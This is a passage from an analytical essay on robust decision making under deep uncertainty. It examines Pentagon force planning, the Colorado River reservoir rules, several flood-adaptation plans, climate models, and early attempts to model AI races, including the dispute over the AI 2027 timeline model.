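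GAO now lists all three recommendations as implemented. It cites the memoranda, the new group and some updated scenarios and data, but mentions no resulting purchase or change in forces. It also notes that the memorandum doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the starting points up to date. The procedure is much closer to what exploratory modelers recommend than it was in 2018, but new rules for analysis don't show that any decision changed.

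### Explanations for limited use

The computing and time required explain part of this record. Brooks and colleagues warned in 1997 that exploration could take tens or hundreds of thousands of runs and more computing power than most study teams had, though computing has become far cheaper since then. SSA was slow because officials wanted everyone to agree on each document and the services wanted enough detail to run their large campaign models. The result resembled the ever-growing combat simulation that Bankes had described in 1992. The munitions study avoided this problem by using a fast model, so the computing and time needed to explore many futures can't be the whole explanation.

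The services' interests probably matter more. Central and service officials told GAO that the services were reluctant to conduct or share analysis that might put their forces at risk. Officials in the central offices added that the services had used their role in drafting the starting points to get their favored forces included. But these offices compete with the services for influence, and the department complained that parts of GAO's report reflected particular organizations' views. The services also said that most of their money is already committed to personnel, existing forces and contracts, so they see little reason to assign scarce analysts to options they can't choose.

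The services caused only part of the trouble. Former civilian analysts told Inside Defense that tension between their offices and the Joint Staff was healthy but often contributed to gridlock (*Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*).

Davis, writing from inside RAND, puts more weight on habit. Clients' representatives sometimes resist going beyond the standard cases. Policymakers are more open to it, but usually only if it helps them reach a decision. In the 1980s, RAND struggled to persuade the military to plan its logistics for the uncertainties of war, and analysts tended to slip back into using standard scenarios. RAND sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to blame its customers, but GAO had no such interest and also found that the services seldom tested key assumptions.

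Secrecy limits the use of these methods and what outsiders can learn about that use. Officials told GAO that restrictions on classified information made it increasingly hard to share analysis across the department. The public version of GAO's report also omits details of some questionable assumptions. A classified study could have changed a purchase without anyone outside knowing, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence of no effect than it would be for a water agency. However, the leaders who wrote the 2016 memorandum had access to classified work and did not credit SSA with any large shift in resources.

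Leaders also have good reasons to want an agreed scenario. Rumsfeld's problem was that every service had its own assumptions, and a common scenario at least lets a secretary compare a proposal for ships with one for aircraft. The National Academies criticize reliance on a worst-case or most-likely scenario because it assumes that a few cases are enough to guide a decision. But if each service explored its own set of futures, the services would again be arguing from different assumptions, though with more data.

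The department could instead ask the services to agree on one ensemble. They would have to negotiate its ranges and models, and each would have reason to favor futures that make its own forces look necessary. A service could achieve this by winning the argument over a single range, as in the merger example.

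## The record in climate and water policy

Water planners have used these methods more than anyone else, and some have had to make binding decisions after seeing the results. The best-documented case is the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have been shrinking since 2000. The case resembles an AI race in one respect, because each state would prefer that the others use less water.

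### The 2012 Basin Study

In 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the Colorado River's main dams, published the Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study with the seven basin states. Each of the study's 23,508 futures combined one of 1,959 sequences of river flow, one of six demand scenarios, and one of two assumptions about how the dams would operate after 2026.

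Tree-ring reconstructions of the past twelve centuries supplied 1,244 of the flow sequences, and climate models supplied only 112. The percentage of all the futures in which a policy gave acceptable results would therefore mostly have measured how it performs in the climate of the past. The conditions under which policies fail, such as a severe eight-year drought, depend much less on this mixture and were the more useful result.

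*Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND looked for those conditions and tested ways to avoid them. The study's planners had grouped proposals for saving or adding water into four portfolios. In one they favored options that seemed feasible and reliable, and in another they favored options that would do less environmental harm. The third combined these two portfolios, and the fourth included only the options they shared. RAND's simulations added a portfolio's options only as the river's condition required them. The study did not choose a portfolio or commit anyone to building anything.

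Total demand rose in all six scenarios. But the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada used about 5.8 million acre-feet in 2023, well below their basic entitlement of 7.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Shortages and federal payments for saving water explain part of the gap, so low use does not prove that demand was low. However, the City of Phoenix (2026) reports using about as much water as it did thirty years ago, although its population has grown by more than 45 percent. As with the projections of solar costs, many runs did not make up for an assumption they all shared.

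### Rules for the river after 2026

The rules that have governed the two reservoirs since 2007 expire in 2026. US law requires an environmental impact statement before a federal decision of this size, and the Bureau of Reclamation built this one around decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), the family of methods that includes RDM. According to its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the bureau tested each option in 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting reservoir levels. It chose the sequences to cover a broad range of conditions with few gaps.

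Specialists then set goals for 17 subjects, from electricity to fish, in three to six meetings on each. One goal might be to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, its dam can't generate electricity and can release water only through outlets that engineers hesitate to rely on for long. An option's robustness is the share of futures in which it meets the goal.

The bureau stresses that it uses this share to rank the options, not as a probability of success. It rejected ordinary risk percentages partly because they can be "highly sensitive to the set of traces used" (a trace is one flow sequence). But shares of 1,200 futures, and rankings based on them, can also be sensitive to which futures are used.

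The search for conditions of failure is easier to defend. The bureau used PRIM on one measure of streamflow at a time, which made the results less accurate but easier to read. It tried 15 measures, such as the average flow in the driest ten years, and set each cutoff so that about 90 percent of the futures predicted to succeed did succeed. For one option, called Supply Driven, the bureau found that Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet in a ten-year drought with an average flow under 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. A governor can understand this result without knowing about the other futures, and hydrologists can measure whether the river is approaching the cutoff.

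The Bureau of Reclamation's draft statement came out in January 2026 with five options and no recommendation. The final version, released in July, added a sixth option, which the bureau preferred. To compare the options, the bureau's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) sorts the futures into four groups by average flow over the next ten years. The table shows the results for the five options that would change the rules in the driest group, where flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year. The figures for cuts include the bureau's assumptions about deliveries to Mexico.

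| Option | Largest yearly cut in deliveries, in million acre-feet | Months with Lake Powell above 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 72% |
| Preferred option, as modeled | 3.6 | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 20% |

Sorting the futures this way is a good answer to the problem of how to weight them, because readers can decide for themselves how dry a future to prepare for. The ranking of the options also depends on which reservoir is considered. Lake Mead drops below 975 feet in 49 percent of months under the preferred option, 56 percent under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59 percent under Enhanced Coordination. The bureau concluded that its preferred option "appropriately balances" such trade-offs, but that is a value judgment that model runs cannot settle.

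The comparison also uses the share of months in which the lake stays high enough, whereas the robustness scores use the share of futures in which a policy meets its goal. A policy that keeps the lake high enough in 62 percent of months might fail at some point in every future. Its robustness would then be zero under the stricter goal of staying above 3,500 feet in every month.

In the driest futures, there may be no acceptable policy. Carly Jerla, who coordinated the impact statement, told a public meeting that in critically dry periods "all alternatives have unacceptable performance". The final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), warns in its summary that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the reservoirs in such futures. A ranking by robustness still puts one option first, so readers also need the performance results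 to see that even the top option does badly in these futures.

In *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*, Brian McNeece (2026) counted 1,600 pages in the draft, with a 66-page summary.

### The states challenge the assumptions

*Reviews are in* (Snider and Yachnin, 2026) reports that states, cities, farm districts and tribes all attacked the draft's options in their comments. Several critics nevertheless praised the method. Phoenix called it a fundamental advance that should continue, and six river experts (Castle, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) were especially impressed by the attempt to analyze policies under deep uncertainty. Most of the technical objections were to what the bureau had included in the analysis or left out.

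The clearest dispute was over future water use in the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming). The bureau varied the river's flow in hundreds of ways, but its main results all used one schedule of Upper Basin demand, from 2016. The Arizona Department of Water Resources (2026) objected that the Upper Basin states had written the schedule and that actual growth had since fallen short of it. In the model, more water for the Upper Basin means less for Arizona. Castle and colleagues put the schedule 40 to 50 percent above recent average demand. They point out that even its starting point exceeds 5.183 million acre-feet a year, the Upper Basin's own estimate of the most it could use.

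The bureau had tested other levels of demand in an appendix. Nearly all the options did better with a steady demand of 4.5 million acre-feet than with 6 million. Arizona quoted this result in its objection and complained that the main conclusions left it out. Defenders of exploratory modeling hope for this kind of challenge, in which a critic uses the analysts' own runs to question an assumption. But the final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), still keeps the appendix separate.

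How much the assumption about Upper Basin water use matters depends on the question. Castle and colleagues think that assuming higher use raises the risk to Lake Powell and the size of the shortages but does not greatly affect key results in dry years. The assumption has a much greater effect on a formula for deciding when Lake Powell should send extra water to Lake Mead, so it can change the policy as well as its results. According to Arizona Department of Water Resources comments, raising assumed use from 4.4 to 5.5 million acre-feet a year can raise the storage required before such a release by 15 million acre-feet.

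Arizona also disputed the starting levels, which came from projections made in November 2024. It said that even the low starting levels were more optimistic than current forecasts. The Interior Department (2026), the bureau's parent agency, reported that both lakes had fallen to record lows by August 2026.

The Upper Basin states objected too, accusing the government of flawed modeling and of exceeding its authority, according to Colorado Politics' *Gov. Jared Polis, Upper Basin states criticize federal draft plan* (2026). Western Water's *Colorado questions federal plan for the Colorado River* (2026) reports that Colorado argued the draft relied on water that might not exist and that the Lower Basin needed larger cuts. The Ute Water Conservancy District, which supplies water in western Colorado, objected that the draft had no measure of how reliable Upper Basin supplies would be.

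Each side thus challenged the assumptions that hurt it, much as the US armed services favored scenarios that suited their own forces. The objections may still be right, but this pattern suggests that publishing assumptions won't settle a dispute between rivals, because they have different reasons for wanting the assumptions changed.

Other objections were about things that no range could show. Phoenix said that the thresholds for success "lack a stated analytic basis" and that some outcomes counted as successes would dangerously disrupt cities. It also complained that the economic analysis covered farming and some recreation but left out the cost of shortages to cities and industry. None of the draft's options included mandatory cuts in the Upper Basin, although Castle and colleagues pointed out that 90 to 95 percent of the water available from Lake Mead downstream comes from there.

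### What the analysis changed

The analysis shaped the options. The Bureau of Reclamation published an online tool that let anyone design rules for the reservoirs and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies, and the tool held more than 500 when it closed in March 2026. The bureau credits the tool with a "major role" in shaping the cuts and releases in Maximum Operational Flexibility, an option that began as a proposal from conservation groups. Federal wildlife and park officials also used the tool to set the goals behind Enhanced Coordination.

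There is less evidence that exploratory modeling determined the government's decision, which was signed on August 21, 2026. The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) gives four main reasons: the long drought, the record-low reservoirs, the failure of the old rules to protect them, and the lack of agreement among the states. It also cites the bureau's comparison of trade-offs, but it mentions deep uncertainty methods only in a later section on environmental review.

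The decision sets limits within which officials will write specific operating rules, normally every two years. Until 2036, annual releases from Lake Powell may range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and cuts to the Lower Basin states may reach 3 million. This flexibility fits the advice of DMDU researchers, but the department attributes it mainly to the worsening drought and the failure to reach a longer agreement. The Lower Basin states had proposed a two-year interim arrangement in May.

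The chosen policy's robustness is also hard to judge. To test it, the bureau had to invent one set of rules that would fit within the limits, and the department says it isn't adopting the cuts in those rules or the way they were shared out. Robalino and Lempert's subsidy followed a fixed rule, which a model can test. But if Lake Powell approaches 3,500 feet, officials will consult the states and decide what else to do, and a model can test that response only if someone assumes what the consultation will produce.

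The analysis did not bring the states to an agreement. The bureau held six training webinars to explain the models and ran preliminary tests of each basin's proposals. It concluded that neither side's proposals were a proper basis for running the two reservoirs together. In the summer of 2025, all seven states were considering the idea behind the Supply Driven option, but they didn't agree on it and later moved away from it. They missed a February 2026 deadline, and meetings of all seven governors also failed. The states disagreed about who must give up water and what a 1922 compact obliges them to deliver, and mapping possible futures can't settle either question. CAP, which runs the canal from the river to Phoenix and Tucson, had asked the bureau to withdraw the draft and warned of litigation. After the final version came out, Snider (2026) wrote in *Interior advances Colorado River plan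 with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona* that a court fight was still possible.

The talks might have gone even worse without a shared model, and nobody can know whether they would have. But the record shows that hostile parties can use the same model, and even praise the method, without reaching an agreement.

### London, the Netherlands and Louisiana

Governments elsewhere have adopted long-term plans that deal with deep uncertainty, though they often considered far fewer futures. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, sets out several routes for protecting London from tidal floods. Each combines measures such as raising walls and improving or replacing the Thames Barrier, and the timing depends on how fast the sea rises. The plan led to a commitment to act, and after a scheduled review in 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream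 of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to choose the long-term option by 2040 and have it in operation by 2070.

The Dutch Delta Programme has more legal force. It has its own commissioner, a fund of more than a billion euros a year, and a major review every six years. The government adopted the programme's main decisions after 2014. New flood standards, which became law in 2017, aim to limit each person's risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year behind the country's main defenses. Planners use scenarios for the distant future, but this limit is an explicit probability, so the Dutch evidently didn't think deep uncertainty about the climate in 2100 prevented them from using probabilities elsewhere.

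Louisiana's coastal master plan is closer to RAND's methods, since RAND helped build the computer tool that compared the projects. The tool searched for the projects that would build the most land and prevent the most flood damage within a budget, under two main scenarios of future conditions. The 2012 plan proposed 109 projects costing $50 billion over 50 years, and the legislature approved it unanimously. The state updated the plan in 2017 and 2023. But testing a project against different sea levels doesn't show whether it will keep its political support. In 2025 the state canceled the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, a project of about $3 billion that was already under construction, after costs had risen and people who fish in the area had opposed it for years.

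In all three places, officials made decisions and spent money. But these cases support the use of adaptive plans and regular reviews more than the modeling of thousands of futures.

### Cutting emissions

Policy on reducing global emissions relies instead mainly on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and climate. Many of them calculate the cheapest way to reach a temperature target. The IPCC's sixth assessment collected more than 3,000 scenarios, many of them from such models. But minimizing cost separately in each run doesn't test whether one policy would work well across all the scenarios.

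Workman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* for moving from optimization to robustness. In a related paper a year earlier, they examined why so many scenarios relied on burning plant material for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Several features of the models favored this technology, even though nobody had used it at anywhere near the required scale. They saw a deeper problem in treating a model's cheapest route as an objective finding about what governments should do. They would prefer analysts and policymakers to work back and forth, using models to explore strategies with people who hold different values.

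Modelers have accepted some of this criticism. In *Exploring the possibility space*, Keppo and colleagues (2021) respond to six common critiques, including those of how the models represent the spread of technology and how people use the results. They argue that critics often treat very different models as if they were the same, and they describe work under way on some of the weaknesses. Modelers can also use a cost-minimizing model to answer a legitimate question, such as how much more a target would cost if a technology weren't available, but problems arise when readers treat the answer as a forecast or a plan.

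Optimization may have remained central in climate policy because no single agency sets the world's emissions, whereas the Environment Agency can decide when to raise a wall. A lack of methods doesn't explain it, because Robalino and Lempert had applied exploratory modeling to carbon taxes and subsidies in 2000. Climate negotiators need a common reference for comparing national promises, and the cheapest route to an agreed temperature provides one, even if its assumptions are doubtful. An AI treaty would also have to be negotiated without a single decision-maker.

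### Counting the successes

It is difficult to say how often these methods influence decisions. Stanton and Roelich (2021) review the methods' practical applicability in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*. Counting published demonstrations, such as the studies of US weapons and of levees on the Po, would greatly overstate the methods' influence, because a published application may not have influenced a decision.

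Published cases are also a biased sample. An agency that tries a method and drops it has little reason to publish anything. The analysts who ran a study often write it up themselves, and they have reason to describe it as useful. In one small example, the Bureau of Reclamation gives the number of people who registered for its online tool, then writes that "it is assumed that many others gained valuable knowledge", but reports no test of what they learned.

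The Colorado River is better evidence than most other case studies, which give only the analysts' side. The law gave opponents a chance to respond, and the bureau published their comments. Those comments are biased too, since states were preparing for a possible lawsuit, but they reveal faults that the bureau's account of its method omits, such as the single demand schedule behind the main results.

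### Rivers and races

Even the strongest of these cases relies on conditions that an AI race lacks, including a long record to check the models against. Models of the Colorado River are based on physics and more than a century of flow records. Analysts could compare a dangerous drought with the worst one on record, and people who distrusted the demand schedule could compare it with measured use.

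The Colorado River also has an authority above the states. New rules had to be in place by October 1, 2026, and the Secretary of the Interior could impose them when the seven states failed to agree. A national government has some of this power over its own AI companies, but no authority can impose rules on the United States and China. Those two countries are more like the seven states, which shared a model and negotiated for years but reached no agreement.

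Water planners can also correct their mistakes. Colorado River officials expect to review the rules every two years, and the Dutch government reviews its programme every six. A bad assumption about rainfall or demand can do serious damage between reviews, but planners will usually have another chance to correct it, which might not be true after an AI catastrophe.

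## Attempts to apply the methods to AI competition

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of AI competition. There are proposals, some partial versions, and a public dispute over a forecasting model whose makers ran it many times but did not test its structure well.

### Proposals

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends these methods to AI governance researchers. The first article, *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, grew out of a 2022 talk and explains the methods. The second sketches how to apply them to AI. An analyst would build an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors (here laboratories, regulators and the public) each follow their own rules. The uncertain inputs might include the number of secret laboratories, the computing power needed to run AGI, and how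 willing the public is to push back. Each policy would combine measures such as audits, licenses and controls on chips. An algorithm would search for combinations that do well in the most dangerous futures, and the analyst would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures.

The series gives no equations or ranges, so it has no results. When a reader asked what such a model might conclude, the author answered that this was hard to say before anyone had built and run one. Critics of exploratory modeling object mainly to how the ranges are chosen, which the series leaves open. For example, an analyst has no data from which to set an upper limit on the number of secret laboratories.

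Another reader raised this problem in the comments, arguing that choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret makes the choice depend on the worst cases, and that leaving out the least plausible of them would be arbitrary too. The author agreed that the objection was justified, but replied that researchers have methods for selecting futures and that the people affected can help choose. This only partly answers the objection. In the merger example, leaving out every value of µ below 4 reverses the rule's recommendation, and the people affected would know no more about µ than the analyst does, although they would have a better claim to make the judgment.

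In a 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, the author reported seeing illustrative scenarios and many probabilistic forecasts in AI governance, but no computational exploratory modeling. The author proposed an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model to their own plans, perhaps with help from a consultancy. It would cover events that race models leave out, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The outcome of a blockade might depend on whether chip factories survived, whether their staff could get to work, and whether the United States had stockpiled chips.

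The proposal explains RDM with the board game Othello. Instead of predicting an opponent's moves, a player tests general strategies in billions of games and learns when each one fails. This works because everyone knows the game's rules, whereas the rules of an AI race are among the things people disagree about.

The author also warns that think tanks that share one base model may fail together. Adding more of them would then give little protection, as with climate models that share code. The author thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and suggests that think tanks coordinate explicitly. Coordination would reduce the risk if they agreed to build on different assumptions, but increase it if they settled on the same ones.

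Later work has recommended the method without filling the gap. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use RDM to decide which capabilities to build for an AI crisis. Like the Pentagon's planners after 2001, officials would ask what they would need in a wide range of scenarios. They would favor capabilities useful in many scenarios, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. According to the paper, this requires little that is new, since governments "need only develop a sufficiently broad, representative set of AI scenarios". But it is hard to say what would make such a set representative when no AI race has finished.

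*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) also cites the RDM literature. These references suggest that people working on AI policy now know about the method, which makes its cost and the shortage of usable models more likely explanations for the gap in applying it to AI competition.

### Partial versions

Some work on AI competition already uses part of the approach. A 2022 draft on knowledge sharing in technology races combines mathematical analysis with computation to vary its assumptions. This can show whether a result holds when the numbers change, but an RDM study would also compare policies across models with different structures.

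RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises explore scenarios about advanced AI without a computational model. Participants respond to a scenario and recommend policies. By October 2025, RAND had held 52 runs of nine scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations in the 2024 exercises varied greatly with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

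People in an exercise can do something that no modeler has programmed, so exercises may reveal possibilities that an ensemble lacks. But each scenario had fewer than six runs on average, so it is hard to tell whether a recommendation came from the scenario or from the particular participants. An analyst could combine the approaches by writing a new model whenever participants respond in a way that the existing models don't allow.

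### The AI 2027 timeline model

The best test so far of what running a model many times can hide comes from a forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superintelligent AI, together with a model of when an important step toward it, a "superhuman coder", might arrive. This is an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Such dates matter for race models because the belief that AGI is near can be enough to break an agreement.

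Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started their forecast from data by METR, which tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters' model projected the 80 percent time horizon forward from 15 minutes until it reached a threshold for a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at 10 years. They drew most inputs from probability distributions and ran the model many times, so its output looked much like an ensemble's.

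In about 40 percent of runs, the time horizon doubled at a steady pace, at first every 4.5 months. In another 40 percent, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined this second curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645, and so on. Their total never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, even with infinitely many doublings, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

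The table shows that the other inputs then matter little. It applies both curves to three pairs of assumptions, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the forecasters' other adjustments.

| Starting time horizon | Threshold | Months to reach it at a steady pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
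| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 | 45 |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve this changes the arrival date of a superhuman coder by only about eight months. An analyst who explored a huge range of starting points and thresholds would find that a superhuman coder always arrived within four years, and might mistake this for a robust conclusion.

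The curve does depend on two inputs, the initial doubling time and the rate at which doublings get shorter. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, instead of 10 percent less, the limit would be 90 months. The original model varied the first input but held the second at 10 percent, so scenario discovery could not have identified the second as important. The full forecast was also more sensitive to its inputs than this curve. When a Reddit user set the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the published code, the most common arrival date was still in 2026, but the median was 2035.

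The runs were also more alike than their labels suggested. Every run included the reasonable assumption that AI would speed up AI research, so progress accelerated even in the runs labeled "exponential". The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated method, in which removing this assumption moved Lifland's median date about four years later.

To show how little the data limited the choice of curve, titotal drew six without endorsing any of them. Someone could defend each one by arguing that certain data points should count less.

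| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The forecasters' accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress accelerates gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
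| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later data can rule out some of these curves. Sarma and colleagues note that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the long-term trend in December 2025. Rival race models are likely to take longer to rule out, because there is no similar stream of data to test them against.

One of the forecasters responded to the critique by arguing that publishing the least bad model available is worthwhile even if it has serious flaws, because readers can then see where the estimates come from and others can criticize the model or build on it. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely each calculation and graph must match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much.

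The dispute supports the forecasters' point about openness. Because the code was public, a stranger could try a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, and titotal could work out why it made so little difference. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed to make several changes.

However, people can see an assumption without understanding what it does. The forecasters described the accelerating curve in words and gave no equation. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero in the code, but had not noticed how strange it was. By then the *AI 2027* website had had almost a million visitors. The forecasters' colleagues shared a graph as the project's prediction, but it did not come from the model, and Lifland later agreed that it was unrepresentative. Most readers saw the story and the graphs,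 and very few looked at the code.

The forecasters revised the model in mid-2025, around the time of the critique. The new version let the 10 percent figure vary and showed how the results changed under different assumptions. It moved Lifland's dates about two years later, to a median of 2030 in the version he preferred. It was also more complicated, and about 90 percent of its runs still switched to the accelerating curve. The group released another model in December 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had by then moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

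They think the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited practical importance. That is true for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but less true for one choosing between a treaty that would take three years to negotiate and a domestic rule it could pass in six months. The critique ends with advice to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, which is also the aim of RDM. But a plan that has to work across all six curves must be useful if superhuman coders arrive within a year and affordable if they never arrive.

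### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues found that the problems in this dispute are common. Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models of AI timelines, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or test them under other assumptions. The *AI 2027* critique was itself a spare-time project. They recommend four remedies for forecasting models:

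- independent researchers should replicate them and vary their main inputs;
- other teams should build competing models with different structures;
- "red teams" should look for futures in which the forecasts break down;
- someone should keep a comparative record of each model's assumptions.

These are close to what exploratory modelers recommend, and would suit AI race models just as well. The record of assumptions would be the easiest place to start, and could list what rivals know about each other, whether they can pause, and whether the first disaster ends the game. Sarma and colleagues also suggest exploratory scenario modeling, but only briefly, as a supplement to existing ways of forecasting AI's effects on the economy.

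They would have governments plan for a range of futures and reassess when certain signs appear, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against treating such signs as automatic triggers, because policy changed little when AI passed several earlier thresholds that once seemed remarkable. Secrecy is also a serious difficulty for adaptive policies in an AI race. Laboratories hold the best data on how far they have automated their research and may not want to share it. The LessWrong proposal adds that if governments keep their progress secret, a warning sign may appear only when it is time to act.

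Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development. Publishing an analysis of a river's possible futures doesn't change its flow, but if a government published an analysis of when to abandon a treaty, its rival might trust the treaty less. An ensemble for an AI race would therefore need some futures in which the rivals have read the analysis.

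### Models written with AI

Diverse ensembles may be lacking partly because someone has to write a new model for every missing mechanism. Language models can now write simulations as small as most race models, and according to the LessWrong proposal, they will make software so cheap that meetings with clients become the larger expense. Researchers on deep uncertainty have also begun to use them. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) applies them to participatory modeling, in which the people affected by a decision help to build the model. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI in place of a panel of experts.

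If models were quick and inexpensive to write, that would help with some objections to exploratory modeling. An analyst who wondered what happens when merged teams keep their best people, or when firms can pause and watch their rivals, could have a version of the model for each case within a day. A small campaign group could do the same to challenge a government's analysis, without hiring a programmer.

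The generated models might be very similar, however, because language models learn from much of the same published writing and may tend to produce the same players, moves and payoffs. A hundred generated models might then add little to the first few, even though the ensemble would look diverse. Similarly, a simulated panel of experts can reproduce disagreements that people have written about, but it can't include what a laboratory's staff have kept to themselves.

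Sarma and colleagues' review provides a little evidence on this, because language models from three companies drafted most of its text. The researchers found invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims in the drafts. They did not see these errors systematically push the analysis in one direction, but stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. This is only weak reassurance about simulations, because a reviewer can check a citation against its source but has nothing to check when every draft leaves out the same idea.

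More models also require more checking. The original *AI 2027* timeline model had only about 300 lines of code, and its critic needed a very long article to explain its faults. Few organizations could examine a hundred generated models with the same care. Other language models could help, but they might overlook the same faults.

Researchers could measure how serious the similarity is by giving the same description of a contest to several language models and several human teams, asking each for a simulation, and counting how often the simulations disagree about which policy is better. AI races would be a poor subject for this test, because the language models have probably read the published race models. A real contest with a known outcome that ended after the language models were trained would be better, because researchers could also check whether any of the simulations had allowed for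 what happened.
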